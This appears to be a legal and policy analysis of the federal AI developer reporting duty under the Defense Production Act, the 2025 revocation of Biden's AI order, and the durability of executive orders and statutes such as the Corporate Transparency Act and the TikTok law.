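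The reporting rule's connection to national security may also help the government defend it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy. But three justices relied on the doctrine in the 2026 tariff case, which involved a statute for foreign emergencies, so the government could not count on an exemption.

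For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, less than three months before BIS proposed its rule. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, so they would not have to defer to BIS's view that AI models are part of the industrial base.

Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still openly grant discretion by statute, and the Court gave the word "appropriate" as an example of how it does so. Section 705 uses that word and adds "in his discretion". A judge would therefore decide independently what national defence and the industrial base include, but would probably give the president considerable freedom to choose what to ask.

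**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits when the government can make people speak, and technology companies have used it successfully against reporting laws. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. The state attorney general could demand those reports but would have kept them confidential, so confidentiality alone would not protect a federal rule from a similar challenge. A few weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they defined terms such as hate speech and disinformation.

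Those laws required companies to give opinions on contested subjects. The number of operations in a training run, the location of a cluster and the result of a completed test are facts, and companies routinely give similar information to tax, securities and safety regulators. The risk for BIS would lie in its detailed questions. Asking a developer to judge whether its own model was too dangerous to release would be close to what the court rejected in California.

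### A legal basis that expires

Congress put an expiry date in the Act from the start. Neenan and Nicastro found that it had renewed the Act 53 times by 2023, often for short periods. Section 717 sets the expiry date, which applies to nearly all of Titles I, III and VII, including section 705. A few provisions are permanent, such as the government's power to review foreign takeovers.

The last long renewal of the Defense Production Act, passed in 2018, expired on 30 September 2025, and most of the Act lapsed for six weeks while much of the government was shut down. On 12 November, Trump signed a law to fund the government until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). The law also extended the Act to that date, and Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026.

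This time Congress extended the Act before it expired. The Senate passed another stopgap funding bill by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August, and the House followed by 370 to 48 on 1 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trump signed it the next day. One sentence in the law moved the expiry date in section 717 from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). On 5 December, the Act had six days left.

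A lapse of the Act would have an uncertain effect on AI reporting. Under section 705, the president may use the section's powers while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but section 717 ends most of Title VII on the expiry date and does not list section 705 among the exceptions. The government could argue that the two-year provision would be pointless unless the power outlived the rest of the Act. Even if a court agreed, the president could seek only information needed to administer or enforce the Act, and little of it would be left to administer. The extra two years would be useful for finishing an investigation but would be a weak basis for starting a new programme of quarterly reports.

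Congress can renew the Act retroactively after a lapse. It did so in August 1991, with effect from the day the Act had expired, 20 October 1990. A retroactive renewal would restore the legal basis for reports that companies had already filed. It would be much less help against a company that had refused to file during the lapse, because the Constitution forbids punishing people for something that was not a crime when they did it.

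Kendler told Congress that if Title I lapsed, Commerce could support procurement only for the armed forces. The military would thus keep some ability to put its own orders first, even while the legal basis for AI reporting was in doubt.

### H.R. 7688

The main bill to renew the Act is H.R. 7688, which Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced in February 2026 with two Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. It would move the expiry date to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 in April. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

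The Service's list of the bill's main changes includes none to the president's power to demand information from companies. The bill would give more information to the officials who coordinate use of the Act, but much of it would come from other agencies. Section 705 would move because Title VII would become Title III. The bill would also define national defence more broadly, with more emphasis on public health, which would slightly widen what the president could ask about. That might help with questions about models and biological weapons.

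Title I would change more. The committee-approved text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would raise the maximum fine for violating Title I from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also delete "or appropriate" from the main power, so a president could compel a contract only if it was necessary for the national defence.

The Congressional Research Service says that the president would also need a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency to use Title I. The bill's wording seems narrower, because it adds the condition only to the subsection about controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. An order to a single AI company might not count as that, in which case the emergency requirement would not protect Anthropic. Even if the requirement applied, it would not be much of an obstacle, because presidents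 keep dozens of national emergencies in force at once.

The bill's most valuable provision for reporting is the extension to 2031, which would keep section 705 in force past the January 2029 inauguration. The next president would inherit the power to ask for information, but the bill would not require them to use it.

### Reissuing the requirement today

As of 5 December 2026, a president could order AI developers to report again, because Section 705 and the survey regulations that BIS used in 2024 are both in force. BIS still runs surveys. In November, according to Newsroom America, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out what was holding back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

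A one-time survey about compute, clusters and security would have a firm legal basis. Quarterly reports would probably survive a court challenge if BIS issued a new rule, explained the connection with national defence and asked only factual questions. Questions about loss of control, or about a developer's opinion of its own model, would carry the most legal risk.

The Act's expiry date is a more immediate problem than the case law. If a president signed the order on 5 December 2026 and gave Commerce the same 90 days that Biden did, the deadline would be 5 March 2027, almost three months after the Act is due to expire. The order would be lawful when signed, but the reporting duty would not have a secure basis until Congress renewed the Act.

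## The revocation of 2025 and what outlasted it

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump revoked it within hours of taking office. The reporting duty ended the same day. Most of Biden's other AI measures lasted longer, and several still operate under new names or with new wording.

### The two orders of January 2025

Trump justified Executive Order 14148 with complaints about diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation (Federal Register, 2025). None of the reasons he gave concerned AI. Section 2(ggg) revokes Biden's AI order, which is listed between an order on COVID-19 vaccination requirements and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In section 3, Trump told his domestic and economic policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders. He also gave his National Security Advisor 45 days to recommend which of Biden's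 national security memoranda to rescind.

Trump gave reasons specific to AI three days later, in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and that some existing policies were barriers to innovation. He did not mention reporting or compute thresholds.

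Section 5(a) of that order required three presidential advisers to review every action taken under Biden's order and identify any that might hinder American "dominance" in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. If an agency could not finish at once, it had to grant every exemption its existing rules permitted. Trump needed this procedure for any final rules because he could not cancel them by order.

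Section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's executive order on AI, as the U.S. Code notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* correctly state. In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrongly attributed the revocation of his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry" to Executive Order 14179, which treats Biden's order as already revoked.

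The reporting duty ended without a wind-down period. The interim thresholds existed only in Biden's order, so they ended when it was revoked, and the proposed BIS rule had never taken effect. Commerce could still have sent out another survey under the Defense Production Act, but it announced none, and Executive Order 14179 gave officials strong reason not to.

The national emergency over malicious cyber activity, declared in 2015, also survived as a legal basis. Trump told the Speaker in a March 2025 letter that it remained in effect. Biden had relied on it for his plan to make cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers.

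### Measures that survived in new wording

Trump's first list of revocations included an order about hiring AmeriCorps alumni that Biden had signed on 16 January 2025, in his last week in office. It did not include Executive Order 14144, on cybersecurity, which Biden signed the same day, or Executive Order 14141, on AI data centres, which he had signed two days earlier.

Trump revoked Biden's data-centre order on 23 July 2025, in section 4 of his own data-centre order, Executive Order 14318. He kept the idea of building data centres on federal land, but dropped Biden's requirement that developers on those sites supply clean power and concentrated on faster permits.

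Trump left Biden's cybersecurity order in force but edited it line by line in June 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). His new section on AI required agencies, by 1 November 2025, to give academic researchers access to data for cyber defence and to start tracking vulnerabilities in AI software alongside other software flaws. He removed a planned trial of AI to defend energy companies, as well as the provisions requiring the government's software suppliers to submit proof that they had developed their products securely.

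In 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued two memoranda on the government's own use of AI, M-24-10 on risk management and M-24-18 on purchasing. Executive Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days to revise both, and OMB replaced them on 3 April 2025. The new versions push agencies harder to adopt AI, but they keep chief AI officers, public inventories of AI systems and minimum safeguards such as testing before use. OMB still had to issue guidance of this kind because Congress had required it in the AI in Government Act of 2020, and Trump himself had ordered the inventories in December 2020.

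Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, survived the 45-day review and lasted until June 2026, when Trump signed a replacement. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, NSM-25 had imposed "ideological mandates" and made the military too dependent on single vendors. Under the new directive, the armed forces and intelligence agencies must quickly adopt models from several vendors and ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system that troops depend on. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier that year probably explains the second requirement.

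### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

Raimondo had set up the AI Safety Institute inside the standards agency NIST in November 2023. The institute did much of the testing that Biden's order called for, but the order had not created it, so the revocation did not abolish it.

On 3 June 2025, her successor, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", MeriTalk reported, but he kept much of the national security work. CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and on foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety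 Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would stay within NIST and be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial models. Biden had given CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, nearly the same role in NSM-25.

Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie thought its core mission was continuing and credited support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition.

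The testing supports MacKenzie's view. When the institute examined an Anthropic model before its release in 2024, it looked mainly at biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards, and most of that fits Lutnick's list. Carvao is more persuasive about the institute's work beyond testing, because a body told to look for demonstrable risks has less reason to study dangers that nobody can yet demonstrate, such as a future model escaping human control.

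NIST's written guidance changed less. Congress had asked for its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, in a 2020 statute, and NIST published it in January 2023, before Biden's order. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration recommended deleting the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but not withdrawing the framework itself. NIST also left in place a 2024 companion guide to generative AI, which it had written at Biden's request.

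### A compute threshold that stayed

One federal rule with compute thresholds survived the change of president unchanged. The Treasury Department rule, which took effect on 2 January 2025, requires Americans to notify the government of certain investments in Chinese companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10^23 operations. It bans such investments if training used more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

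Biden's 2023 order behind this rule was not on Trump's list of revocations. In December 2025, Congress gave the investment programme its own statute as part of the annual defence bill. The new administration evidently accepted a reporting requirement that used training compute, at least one that applied to investors and concerned China.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule became a regulation, which the reporting requirement never did. BIS issued it in the last week of Biden's presidency under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Jenner & Block describes three tiers of countries: the United States and 18 close allies could get advanced chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced caps, and arms-embargoed countries such as China could get none.

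The rule also contained the first American export controls on model weights. They applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, unless the developer had published the weights. Companies could not send covered weights to the third tier. Elsewhere, only companies based in the first tier could store them, in data centres that met strict security standards.

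Most exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained to clients. Public comments were due the same day. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia and other companies had opposed the rule from the start, and in April seven Republican senators asked Lutnick to withdraw it. Two days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule.

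Legally, the announcement changed only the instructions to enforcement staff. Commerce seems to have been unsure how to describe the rest of its action. GAO noticed that Commerce wrote on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but wrote in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. When GAO asked, Commerce said it had only begun the process.

GAO decided that the refusal to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress. It relied on its January 2026 decision that reached the same conclusion about a press statement in which the National Credit Union Administration told certain credit unions that they no longer had to report their income from overdraft fees. If BIS had finished its AI reporting rule and then dropped it by press release, GAO would very likely have called that a rule too.

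An agency has more freedom if it only delays penalties. GAO found in 2024 that a year's grace period for student borrowers did not have to be submitted to Congress, because their payments stayed due and interest kept accruing. Commerce, however, set aside every obligation in the Diffusion Rule for everyone, with no end date. It also told GAO that the decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which undercut its argument that the decision was an internal matter.

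GAO's finding had little practical effect. It could have helped Congress pass a Congressional Review Act resolution against the refusal to enforce, but Trump could have vetoed that resolution.

Under section 4821 of Title 50, BIS can make export rules without the APA's notice-and-comment process. The usual justification is that if BIS proposed a new chip control and took comments for two months, foreign buyers could stock up in the meantime. BIS can also loosen controls without delay. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which BIS published directly as a final rule, replaced a presumption against licensing certain chips for China with case-by-case review.

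The same section also exempts export rules from the APA's provisions on judicial review, so anyone challenging the repeal of an export rule ordinarily cannot rely on the *State Farm* test. Neither exemption applies when BIS regulates under the Defense Production Act. On paper, a final reporting rule would therefore have been harder to repeal than the Diffusion Rule was.

In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after the announcement. The change took effect on publication, followed by a 60-day comment period. BIS noted that nobody had ever enforced the rule.

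BIS could have published a rescission at any time, so procedure does not explain the 18-month delay. It had promised a replacement and wanted to keep parts of the old rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed the control on model weights, and with it the 10^26 threshold. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The law firm adds that exporters were unsure in the meantime which parts of the old rule still applied, because some parts had only codified older guidance.

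The replacement has a compute threshold of a different kind. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates this figure by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. For 16-bit arithmetic the threshold works out at

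12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second.

About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that threshold. Biden's reporting rule applied to clusters about 130 times as large, and their owners had to report them but didn't need permission.

For years, BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule considerably narrows the gap this left in export controls. Exporters can send chips to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without the new licence if they meet certain reporting requirements.

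### Explaining the pattern

| Measure | What happened to it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in Biden's AI order (October 2023) | Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and did not replace the duty | Ended |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Commerce stopped enforcement in May 2025; BIS rescinded most of it in November 2026 | Ended, apart from a few provisions |
| Executive Order 14141 on data centres (January 2025) | Trump replaced it in July 2025 | Rewritten |
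| OMB memoranda on government AI (2024) | OMB replaced them in April 2025 | Rewritten |
| National security memorandum (October 2024) | Trump replaced it in June 2026 | Rewritten |
| AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | Lutnick renamed it and narrowed its focus in June 2025 | Rewritten |
| Executive Order 14144 on cybersecurity (January 2025) | Trump amended it in June 2025 | Kept in part |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023) | The administration recommended edits in July 2025 | Kept |
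| Treasury's investment rule (in force January 2025) | Congress gave the programme its own statute in December 2025 | Kept |

How well known a measure was explains when it was revoked better than whether it survived. Republicans had campaigned against Biden's AI order, and the new administration revoked it on its first day. NSM-25, which few people outside government followed, lasted another 17 months. The AI Safety Institute was also well known, but it kept most of its work.

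For measures with a partisan label, the name changed more than the substance. Lutnick took "safety" out of the institute's title, but its staff kept testing models. Trump kept much of a cybersecurity order that Biden had signed four days before leaving office. By November 2026, under an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, the Bureau of Industry and Security was writing "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

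Industry support explains two of the outcomes well. Chip companies opposed the Diffusion Rule and got it withdrawn, and industry groups wanted the government to keep a testing body, which it did. Industry support is a poor explanation for the loss of the reporting duty, which was the first thing to be dropped even though the main trade associations had asked BIS only for fewer reports. But the associations had no reason to defend the duty, and the safety groups that wanted it had little influence with the new administration.

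The new administration also kept measures that served its aims in data centres, cyber defence and military AI. This explanation is probably true, but it is too easy to apply after the fact. Quarterly reports on frontier models would have been useful too, at least by June 2026, when the administration was seeking developers' voluntary cooperation on their most advanced models.

Who had to carry out a rule is a somewhat better guide to whether it survived. The reporting duty, the clean-power condition and the proof of security required of software suppliers put burdens on American companies, and Trump dropped all three. The OMB memoranda and NSM-25 were mainly instructions to federal agencies. Any president needs such instructions, so Trump rewrote them. Burdens on companies fared better when the aim was to restrict China, as with the Treasury rule and the November 2026 export controls.

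There is at least one exception. In the amended cybersecurity order, Trump kept a plan to require companies that sell internet-connected consumer devices to the government to put a security label on them by January 2027. There are too few cases to separate these explanations cleanly. But under most of them, the reporting duty was poorly placed to survive, because it fell on American developers, had little to do with China, and was in an order that Trump had promised to revoke.

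## How long other orders and statutes have lasted

Nine measures and one change of president are too few to show what usually makes presidential action last. Political scientists have studied thousands of executive orders, and most of those orders stayed in force after the presidents who issued them left office.

### Executive orders since 1937

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, examined orders from 1937, when systematic records begin, to 2013. Presidents had revoked about a quarter of them. Thrower used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It follows each order from its signing until a president revoked it or the data ended, so orders still in force in 2013 count as evidence too. The model has the form

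h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

where h(t) is the risk of revocation at age t for an order that has lasted that long, and h₀(t) is the risk for a baseline order of the same age. The variable x is 1 if the order has some feature and 0 if it doesn't, and β measures how much the feature matters. If e^β is 0.8, the feature lowers the risk by 20% at every age. The full model includes several such features at once.

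Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, a set of study notes on the article, gives the size of the main effects. Orders signed under divided government, when the other party controlled at least one chamber of Congress, had a 20% lower risk of revocation. Thrower's explanation is that such orders tend to be moderate compromises. The risk was 30% lower for orders resting on recent statutory authority, and 24% lower for foreign policy orders than for domestic ones. The risk rose when the other party held the White House and fell in election years.

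These effects are modest. If an order has a 25% chance of being revoked over some period, lowering the risk by 20% reduces that chance to about 21%, because 0.75^0.8 is about 0.79. Lowering the risk by 30% reduces the chance to about 18%.

A single order also distorts the data. In 1986 Ronald Reagan used it to revoke more than 360 obsolete orders, about 23% of all the revocations Thrower counted, and Thrower's main effects are weaker when those revocations are excluded. Political reversals are rarer than the overall figure suggests. Among non-ceremonial orders signed between 1937 and 2020, the chance of revocation in the next full presidential term was about 11%. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the successor came from the other party.

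Orders that sell, move or set aside government property or staff last longer than orders that need continuing enforcement. Presidents have revoked 21% of the orders dealing with property or staff, and 30% of those needing enforcement. In 2015, for example, Barack Obama recalled grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles that the Pentagon had passed to police forces. Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, but some of Michigan's vehicles had already ended up as targets at a National Guard range. By comparison, Biden's reporting duty left behind only some confidential reports and whatever officials had learned from them.

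Biden's AI order looked fairly ordinary on Thrower's factors. Republicans held the House when he signed it, which should have helped it last, but the statute behind the reporting duty dated from 1950 and the next president came from the other party. The Republican promise to repeal the order probably mattered more. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* notes that new administrations face pressure to act quickly on campaign promises, and that executive orders are among their most expedient tools.

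The historical averages may also understate the risk of revocation today. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017. Trump made far more rescissions, 78, on his first day in 2025, though that count includes memoranda.

### Federal programmes

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, traced the federal domestic programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003 and found that it commonly restructured or ended them, and often changed their budgets substantially. They argue that a programme is most at risk when the partisan make-up of Congress differs sharply from that of the Congress that created it.

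Comparing the rate at which programmes end with Thrower's 25% doesn't show whether statutes or executive orders last longer. One statute can create dozens of programmes, and Congress can end a programme by cutting off its funding without repealing anything. An executive order counts as in force until a president formally revokes it, even if officials stopped using it decades ago. Presidents and Congress also choose different subjects, and many orders deal with routine management of the government, which gives a successor little reason to change or revoke them.

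Some executive action also lasts because it creates supporters. *Persistent Unilateral Action* challenges the common view that a president's measures are easier to reverse than legislation. A sympathetic president can strengthen a weak interest group, which then softens opposition to the policy. The AI reporting rule had little chance to strengthen the safety groups that had supported it, because the government kept the reports confidential and the groups gained neither information nor influence.

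### The Mexico City policy and Executive Order 12866

The Reagan administration announced the Mexico City policy at a 1984 population conference in that city. It requires foreign organisations that want American family-planning money to agree not to perform or promote abortion as a method of family planning, even with their own funds. Clinton ended the policy in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Obama ended it in 2009. Trump restored and expanded it in 2017, Biden ended it in 2021, and Trump restored it again in 2025. Each reversal came within nine days of an inauguration.

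No president has revoked Clinton's Executive Order 12866, signed in September 1993. It requires agencies to send significant regulations to a White House office for review before publishing them, with an analysis of costs and benefits for the largest. It replaced a 1981 order of Reagan's but kept the central idea. George W. Bush and Biden each amended Clinton's order, and the next president undid the amendments both times. In February 2025 Trump extended the order to agencies that had long been exempt, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission.

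In *Why Revoking Trump's Executive Orders Isn't Enough To Undo Their Effects*, Thrower argues that presidents have institutional motives as well as partisan ones, and are more likely to keep an inherited order if it adds to their influence. Regulatory review gives every president more control over the agencies. The Mexico City policy adds nothing to a president's power, and reversing it is an easy way to show supporters which side the president is on.

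AI reporting has something in common with both. Like regulatory review, it gives the executive branch information that any president could use, whatever they think of AI. But the reporting duty burdened companies, while regulatory review burdens agencies, and businesses often welcome that check on their regulators. A closer precedent may be the union notice for federal contractors, which presidents repeatedly imposed and revoked.

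One change of party is too little evidence to tell whether AI reporting would alternate in the same way. If a Democratic president reissued Biden's order, it would be an obvious one for the next Republican president to revoke. Reporting might last longer if a Republican president adopted it as a national security measure, because both parties would then have used it.

### The Corporate Transparency Act

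A statute would protect the duty from revocation, but an administration can still leave a statute with little practical effect. The Corporate Transparency Act is an especially close comparison because it is also a reporting law. Congress passed it on 1 January 2021 to stop criminals from hiding money in anonymous shell companies. It was part of an annual defence bill that Trump had vetoed for other reasons, so it became law with the votes of two-thirds of both chambers.

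The Act requires companies to report who owns or controls them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. Congress gave the Treasury a year to write the rules. FinCEN published the main one in September 2022, nine months late, and it took effect in January 2024. It covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Most had until 1 January 2025 to file.

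Weeks before that deadline, a federal judge in Texas blocked the Act nationwide, and another judge there suspended the reporting rule in January 2025. The government fought both orders. The Supreme Court lifted the first on 23 January, three days after Trump took office, and the second judge lifted the other, which was the last nationwide block, on 18 February. FinCEN set a new deadline of 21 March, but on 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against American citizens or domestic companies.

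FinCEN then made the change law in an interim final rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025). It used a clause that lets the Treasury exempt "any entity or class of entities" if reports from them would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful against crime. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security both agreed in writing, as the clause requires. FinCEN said the new administration had reassessed the balance between the reports' usefulness and their burden. It cited its own 2022 estimate that initial reports would cost companies $21.7 billion in the first year, which is roughly $680 each.

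As Bisanz and colleagues' figures show, the exemption left about 20,000 foreign companies under the rule, one for every 1,600 it had covered before.

Meanwhile, legal challenges to the Act kept failing. In December 2025 a federal appeals court reversed a ruling against it (Hardy, Granwell and Danch 2025, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*). The judges found that Congress could require the reports under its power over commerce and that the requirement was not an unreasonable search. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two more challenges, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*.

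On 11 August, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced a final rule that made the exemption permanent and said that FinCEN would delete the information Americans had already reported. A later administration could reverse the exemption with a new rule, but it would have to collect the deleted data again.

On 27 October, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon. They claim, among other things, that FinCEN violated the Act, skipped required steps and did not properly consult the two officials whose agreement it needed (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule*, 2026). They want the court to strike down both the interim and the final rule and to stop the deletion. Domestic companies might have to report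 again if the states win, but the suit changes nothing for now (Sidley, *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*).

The Treasury has a fair textual argument, since "any" class of entities has no stated upper limit. Its factual finding looks weaker because Congress built the database thinking ownership records would help investigators, but the Treasury has decided that the records of 99.9% of companies would not be highly useful to them.

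### The TikTok law

The 2024 law on TikTok's sale had no such exemption clause. From 19 January 2025, it barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, had sold the American business. The president could grant one extension of up to 90 days, but only after certifying to Congress that a sale was well advanced. The maximum penalty was $5,000 for each American user, or $850 billion for 170 million users.

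The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before it took effect. Techdirt's *SCOTUS* (2025) pointed out the same day that the outgoing Biden administration did not want to enforce it. On 20 January, Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days. He made no certification to Congress and renewed the pause in April, June and September.

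App stores still had reason to worry about a later president, so the Justice Department wrote to them. Rozenshtein, a law professor who published the letters, lists ten recipients, including Apple, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The department told Google that the company had "committed no violation of the Act" and that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it. The Obama administration did not go that far when it deferred deportations. As the journalist Savage points out, it said it could revoke the deferral and did not claim to have made anyone's presence lawful.

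The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a year late. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati firm MGX together own 45% of the new American company, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit. KION reports that a ByteDance-controlled company still manages TikTok's American advertising and online shopping.

The TikTok law had some effect even though nobody enforced it, because ByteDance would hardly have given up control of such a valuable business without the threat of a ban. But Trump decided when to apply the deadline and whether the sale was good enough. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) reports that in July 2026, government lawyers also interpreted the word "owned" narrowly in a separate statute that had kept TikTok off government devices, and concluded that federal agencies could use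 the app again.

### Why courts rarely force enforcement

The leading case on non-enforcement is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the prisoners sued. The Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

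Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that an agency has to decide where its limited staff and money will do the most good, and that judges are badly placed to second-guess that decision. He added that an agency that does nothing uses no coercive power against anyone, and that its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges.

Congress can rebut the presumption by setting guidelines for enforcement in the statute. The Court also left open whether judges could step in if an agency adopted a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its legal duties. Suspending the TikTok law for everyone it covered looks much like such a policy. But a challenger must also show a concrete injury, and in *United States v. Texas* (2023) the Court held that two states could not sue to make federal officials arrest more immigrants.

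FinCEN's exemption is easier to challenge because it is a regulation, so courts can review it and apply the *State Farm* test to the agency's reasons. The states can also point to an injury, since their investigators use the ownership data, although the government may dispute whether that is enough. The same distinction would matter for a federal AI reporting statute. The agency in charge would have to defend its reasons if it raised the compute threshold by regulation until no model crossed it, but a court would probably not intervene if the agency just stopped pursuing companies that failed to report.

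### Budgets, staff and deadlines

Congress can disable a statute by withholding the money to carry it out. Federal law lets people who lost their gun rights because of a conviction apply to have them restored. Starting in 1992, Congress barred the firearms bureau each year from spending money on applications from individuals. In *United States v. Bean* (2002), the Supreme Court held that applicants could not go to a judge instead, because the bureau had not denied their applications.

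Vacancies can have a similar effect. The Federal Election Commission has six seats and needs four votes to open an investigation. It had fewer than four members for most of the period from September 2019 to December 2020, which included a presidential election. The campaign finance laws stayed in force, but without four members the commission could not vote to penalise anyone for breaking them.

A statute that depends on regulations can also stall before it takes effect. Congress gave financial regulators until April 2011 to restrict bonuses that encourage bankers to take excessive risks, and in 2024 several were still proposing rules. Courts are more willing to order an agency to issue an overdue rule than to order it to enforce an existing one. The APA lets them compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", and a fixed date in the statute makes the delay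 easier to prove. But the usual result is a new timetable, and the judge does not normally decide how strict the rule must be.

### What companies still risk

The government has five years to pursue violations of the TikTok law, the same limit that applies to export violations. It could therefore pursue an app store until January 2030 for breaking the law on 19 January 2025. That is a year after the next president takes office, and Techdirt's *Don't Worry About That Pesky Law Congress Passed* suggests that this is why the Attorney General offered the companies more than a promise not to prosecute.

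It is doubtful whether the Attorney General's letters bind her successors. Legal experts told Savage that Trump was in effect claiming a constitutional power to immunise private parties, and a Lawfare article calls the letters' claims "astonishing in their breadth". The companies would still have a good defence. In 1973 the Supreme Court allowed a chemical company to argue that the government's own regulations had misled it into thinking its discharges were legal, and a letter from the Attorney General is at least as strong a basis for that argument.

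An unenforced statute can also create legal risk through private contracts. Loan agreements and commercial contracts often require a company to comply with all applicable laws, so a company that ignores the statute may be in breach even if the government never prosecutes. Given that risk, many companies would rather file a report than explain to a lender why they stopped.

Domestic companies that no longer file ownership reports are safer, because the exemption makes not filing legal. If the Oregon court strikes down the exemption, they may have to file again, but FinCEN would probably have to set a new deadline before it could penalise anyone.

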